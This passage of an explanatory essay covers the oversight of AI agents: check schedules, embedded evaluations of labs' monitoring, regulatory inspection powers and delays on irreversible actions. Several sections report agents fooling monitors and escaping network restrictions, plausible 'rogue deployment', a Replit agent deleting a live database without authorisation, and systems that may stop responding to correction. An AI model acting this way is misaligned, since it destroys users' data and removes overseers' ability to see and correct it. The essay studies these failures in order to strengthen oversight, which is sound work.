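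A single check at the end of the 100 units gives a smaller limit, about 1%. Li and colleagues warn against using these limits to judge which schedule is better, because the 3.8% counts every failed check, even if a later one repairs the damage. The 1% also depends on the reviewer being able to repair 100 units of work as reliably as 13, and on errors doing no lasting harm before she sees them. Neither is likely in practice, which is the main reason to check more often.

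A value of 0.99 for $q$ also looks optimistic. In METR tests mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, monitors had an average catch rate of 52%, or 80% when they could read the agent's reasoning. If the checks repaired 80% of errors, the 3.8% limit would become 56%. Adding a person doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Reviewers also sometimes turn correct outputs into wrong ones, which the calculation assumes never happens.

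### When the agent changes between checks

Suppose $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.8 and nobody notices at first. The formula would now allow only three units between checks, but the checks still come every 13, so the agent reaches about 95% of them with an error. If $q$ is still 0.99, the limit on the overall risk rises only to 7.3%. Reviewers would probably notice the change, because they would be making more than seven corrections per task instead of about four.

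A transition that weakens the checks is more dangerous. If the agent makes errors as often as before but the checks repair only half of them, the limit rises to 89%. The reviewers then make about two corrections per task instead of four, so anyone who judges the agent by the number of corrections will think it has improved.

The formula also gives the most reliable agents the fewest checks. At $p = 0.99$, an agent can complete 68 units between checks. If it goes wrong just after a check, it can do damage throughout the next 68 units, and the time $D$ until detection is about five times as long as for the less reliable agent. A developer can limit this delay by capping the interval regardless of the agent's record, although most of the extra checks will find nothing.

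### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outsiders usually can't make these checks on the agents that AI companies use internally, because only employees have access to the systems. In an embedded assessment, a developer gives independent evaluators roughly the access its own staff have to internal systems, colleagues and documents. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, but unlike an embedded monitor, they can bring their own standards and look beyond the existing logs.

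In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, in the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found that the monitoring missed some kinds of agent activity altogether, and that even where monitors were running, agents could fool them. METR considered one flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing only the model over the internet would probably have missed it, which is good evidence for giving evaluators this kind of access.

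The pilot covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR's account of it doesn't mention testing whether staff dealt with alarms in time. METR used the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with tests of models that participating companies had shared. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for some form of "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

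METR and Redwood Research's later investigation at OpenAI shows how much time and money this work can take. They spent three times as long on site as planned, and running the AI models that helped them analyse the transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost about $400,000. Even so, they couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity.

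The findings also go out of date as the company changes its systems. If a fault can appear at any time and evaluators visit every $T$ months, the fault will be present for $T/2$ months on average before the next visit. That is six months with annual visits and about six weeks with quarterly ones. But OpenAI's agents replaced their message board within days. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a separate investigation after any serious incident.

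In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

A permanent team could also test a company's fixes, which METR and Redwood Research had not done when they published their October review of OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a report from a continuous assessment yet.

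### Who can end the assessment?

Evaluators can work in a company's offices only while the company lets them. Charnock and colleagues discuss procedures for revoking access quickly, which would help contain a leak of secrets. They also discuss exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. A company could also use either measure to stop an inquiry that was about to embarrass it.

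Charnock and colleagues recommend several safeguards against this. The evaluators would keep editorial control of their reports, and a developer that refused them information would have to explain why. They could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. A fixed publication date would also help, because outsiders would notice if a report didn't appear. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, a developer willing to accept the bad publicity can end it.

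Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that no arrangement of this kind can be adequate if it depends on the developer's cooperation. On this view, governing means judging somebody else, so a developer that judges itself isn't governing, just as a football team can't referee its own match. Outside regulation has the same problem, because regulators learn about AI systems mainly from developers' reports. Cooperation also becomes less reliable as the threat becomes more serious, so the arrangement is weakest when people most need it. Sawaf's example is the open letter of March 2023 that asked developers to pause the largest training runs for six months, which none of them did.

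Sawaf's remedy is a separate layer of judgement between an AI system and its users. The layer would check each request before the system received it, and each response or action before it took effect. It would apply rules written by public authorities, and the company running the AI system could not build, host or maintain it. An auditor can examine a company's books once a year, but this layer would have to work as fast as the AI system.

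The developers' pauses later in 2026 support part of this diagnosis, since each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. But the layer would still depend on the developer's cooperation. The developer would have to connect the layer to its system, and as long as it held the weights, it could run another copy without the layer. Agents might also find a way around the layer, as OpenAI's agents did with their network restrictions. Sawaf argues for the design's structure and leaves testing to later research, so nobody knows how often the layer would make mistakes or how much it would slow a system down.

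Sawaf's precedents also point to a somewhat different conclusion, that an evaluator in the developer's own offices could be independent enough if the developer had no power to send her away. The precedents include company audits and the approval of medicines, both of which require a judge separate from the company. Yet a company normally pays its own auditor, and the American drug regulator relies heavily on trial data that manufacturers collect. These arrangements can still work because the law requires listed companies to be audited and new medicines to be approved before they are sold.

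### What public authorities can inspect

Only a law can reliably take that power from a developer. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the powers available under European law. National authorities can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. The AI Office has similar powers to investigate developers whose general-purpose models the AI Act classes as a systemic risk, though it needs help from national authorities to use physical coercion. Depending on the case, the authorities can fine a company or require it to withdraw a model from the market.

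The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any inspection under these powers yet, so it is unclear how much inspections will reveal. For now, the Commission depends largely on what developers tell it. They have to notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to reach the threshold for systemic risk. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, they also submit a general safety framework and a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that such information can be accurate when the company supplies it and still not cover what an agent does after gaining new tools or starting work somewhere else.

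The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers well. It had about 125 employees in late 2025, including economists, lawyers and people who promote AI research. METR has 30, who concentrate on the risks from agents. Gardhouse and colleagues put salaries for senior technical staff at the AI Office between $52,000 and $109,000, while METR offers its technical staff between $200,000 and $340,000. The Commission could therefore have a legal right to examine a model but too few people who can understand what they find.

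In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators should observe autonomous systems while they operate, instead of mainly reviewing them afterwards. Reviewers would have real-time access to logs, test results and documentation, and possibly the authority to suspend a system. They couldn't read that much material without using AI themselves. The Mills Review, a 2026 study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, recommends that the authority develop AI agents for supervision, partly because a change to a widely used model can affect many firms at once without looking serious to any one of them.

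A supervisor who reads every bank's logs could notice such a pattern, but she would still be relying on the banks' internal records. She would need to compare each bank's logs with something that bank doesn't control, such as other banks' records of payments from it. If her agents ran on the same few models as the banks' agents, they might make the same mistakes.

The law can also discourage firms from monitoring themselves. Close monitoring produces evidence against the firm and gives it a duty to act, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim that it didn't know about a fault. Reed and colleagues expect firms to prefer ignorance in these circumstances. Regulators could reduce the temptation by penalising firms as heavily for failing to look for faults as for failing to correct them.

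Reed and colleagues also describe how British financial regulation already reaches technology suppliers. A financial firm that outsources its computing must make sure the supplier will cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Suppliers have responded by offering these customers special terms, so a regulator can gain access to a company by placing requirements on customers the company wants to keep. AI companies may resist similar terms because they can't predict how their agents will behave.

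The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier then has to assess itself every year and test how it would handle a serious disruption. But the Treasury can use this power only once the financial system already depends on the supplier, and by then, as the Collingridge dilemma describes, the supplier is harder to control.

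### Delaying actions that can't be undone

An agent may do irreversible damage before any of these people notice a problem. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without authorisation during a code freeze, when it should have changed nothing. They recommend a check before every serious irreversible action, regardless of when the next check is scheduled.

Collingridge advised people to prefer corrigible decisions, and a delay can make an agent's individual actions more corrigible. Instead of deleting a file at once, for example, the computer puts the deletion in a queue. It carries out the request only after somebody approves it, or after a fixed time in which no monitor raises an alarm. If $W$ is the waiting time, people can prevent the harm when

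$$W \ge D + R$$

where $R$ is now the time they need to cancel the action. Take a monitor that raises an alarm ten minutes after a suspicious request, and staff who then have 30 minutes to investigate, as under OpenAI's new rule. A one-hour delay would leave them enough time, but an agent that could act immediately would have finished long before they decided. Charnock and colleagues note that developers often review agents' activity only after the event, so even an accurate monitor may be too late without a delay.

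Holding only irreversible actions for review takes less reviewer time than checking every action. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them irreversible, and a reviewer needs six minutes to check each action. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours. Checking only the irreversible ones would take ten, and the other 9,900 wouldn't have to wait. However, some irreversible actions, such as braking a car, can't wait for review.

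Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. Even an ordinary web request can carry secrets out of the company, and nobody can retrieve them afterwards. Many reversible actions can also add up to something that people can't easily undo. A hospital could reverse any one change that an agent made to its records system, but after a thousand changes the staff may no longer know how to work without the agent. A queue for irreversible actions would let every change through, because none of them is irreversible by itself.

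A proposal called the "Emptiness Window" would impose the delay only at dangerous times. The system would go on observing, reasoning and learning, but for a limited period it couldn't deploy code, make payments or grant permissions. The window would open when three conditions held together:

- The system mostly relies on its own confidence, and not on outside evidence, when it decides to act.
- Its behaviour barely changes when people impose new constraints.
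- It takes irreversible actions faster than people can correct them.

The third condition multiplies the rate of irreversible actions by the time a correction takes. If an agent takes two such actions a minute and reviewers need 30 minutes to respond, it can take 60 before the first correction arrives. The correction period would end once people had verified that the system was responding to them again.

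The proposal came out of a small research group's work on grokking. The group suspects that a system that has reorganised itself internally may begin to filter out attempts to correct it. It admits that it has no clean evidence that the windows help in real systems. It is least sure about where to set the triggers, and it doesn't know whether large language models go through distinct transitions or only a series of overlapping changes. It suggests testing the idea by measuring how strongly a system responds to correction before and after a transition. If the response doesn't weaken, the group's account is probably wrong.

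Even if the account is right, the trigger works only if a monitor recognises the transition, and embedded monitors may fail to do so. A delay that always applies requires recognising only the type of action, so it is safer wherever an organisation can wait.

### Combining fast and slow checks

The remedies differ greatly in speed and cost, and in who can switch them off.

| Remedy | When it can catch a problem | Main cost | Who can end it |
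|---|---|---|---|
| Regular checks against outside information | At the next check, up to 13 units later in the example | Reviewers' time, and tests of how well the checks work | The organisation running the agent |
| Embedded assessment | Within days or weeks while evaluators are on site | Scarce experts, secure workspace and computing | The developer, unless a law prevents it |
| Separate layer of judgement | Before an action takes effect, if the design works | Unknown without tests | Anyone who controls a route around it |
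| Public inspection | Probably weeks or months after a problem begins | Specialist staff on public salaries | Legislators |
| Delayed irreversible actions | Before the action takes effect, if the check succeeds | Waiting time, and a review of the actions in the queue | The organisation running the agent |

Embedded evaluators and public inspectors are too slow to approve an agent's individual actions, but they can test the checks that do. An evaluator could plant 50 harmful requests in the queue and count how many the checks stop. If the checks stopped 45, her estimate of $q$ would be 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.78 to 0.97. With $q$ at 0.9, the limit on the risk in the 100-unit example would be 33% instead of 3.8%.

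She could repeat the test whenever the developer changed the agent or the monitor, without understanding how either worked. The test would cover only the kinds of harmful request she had thought to plant.
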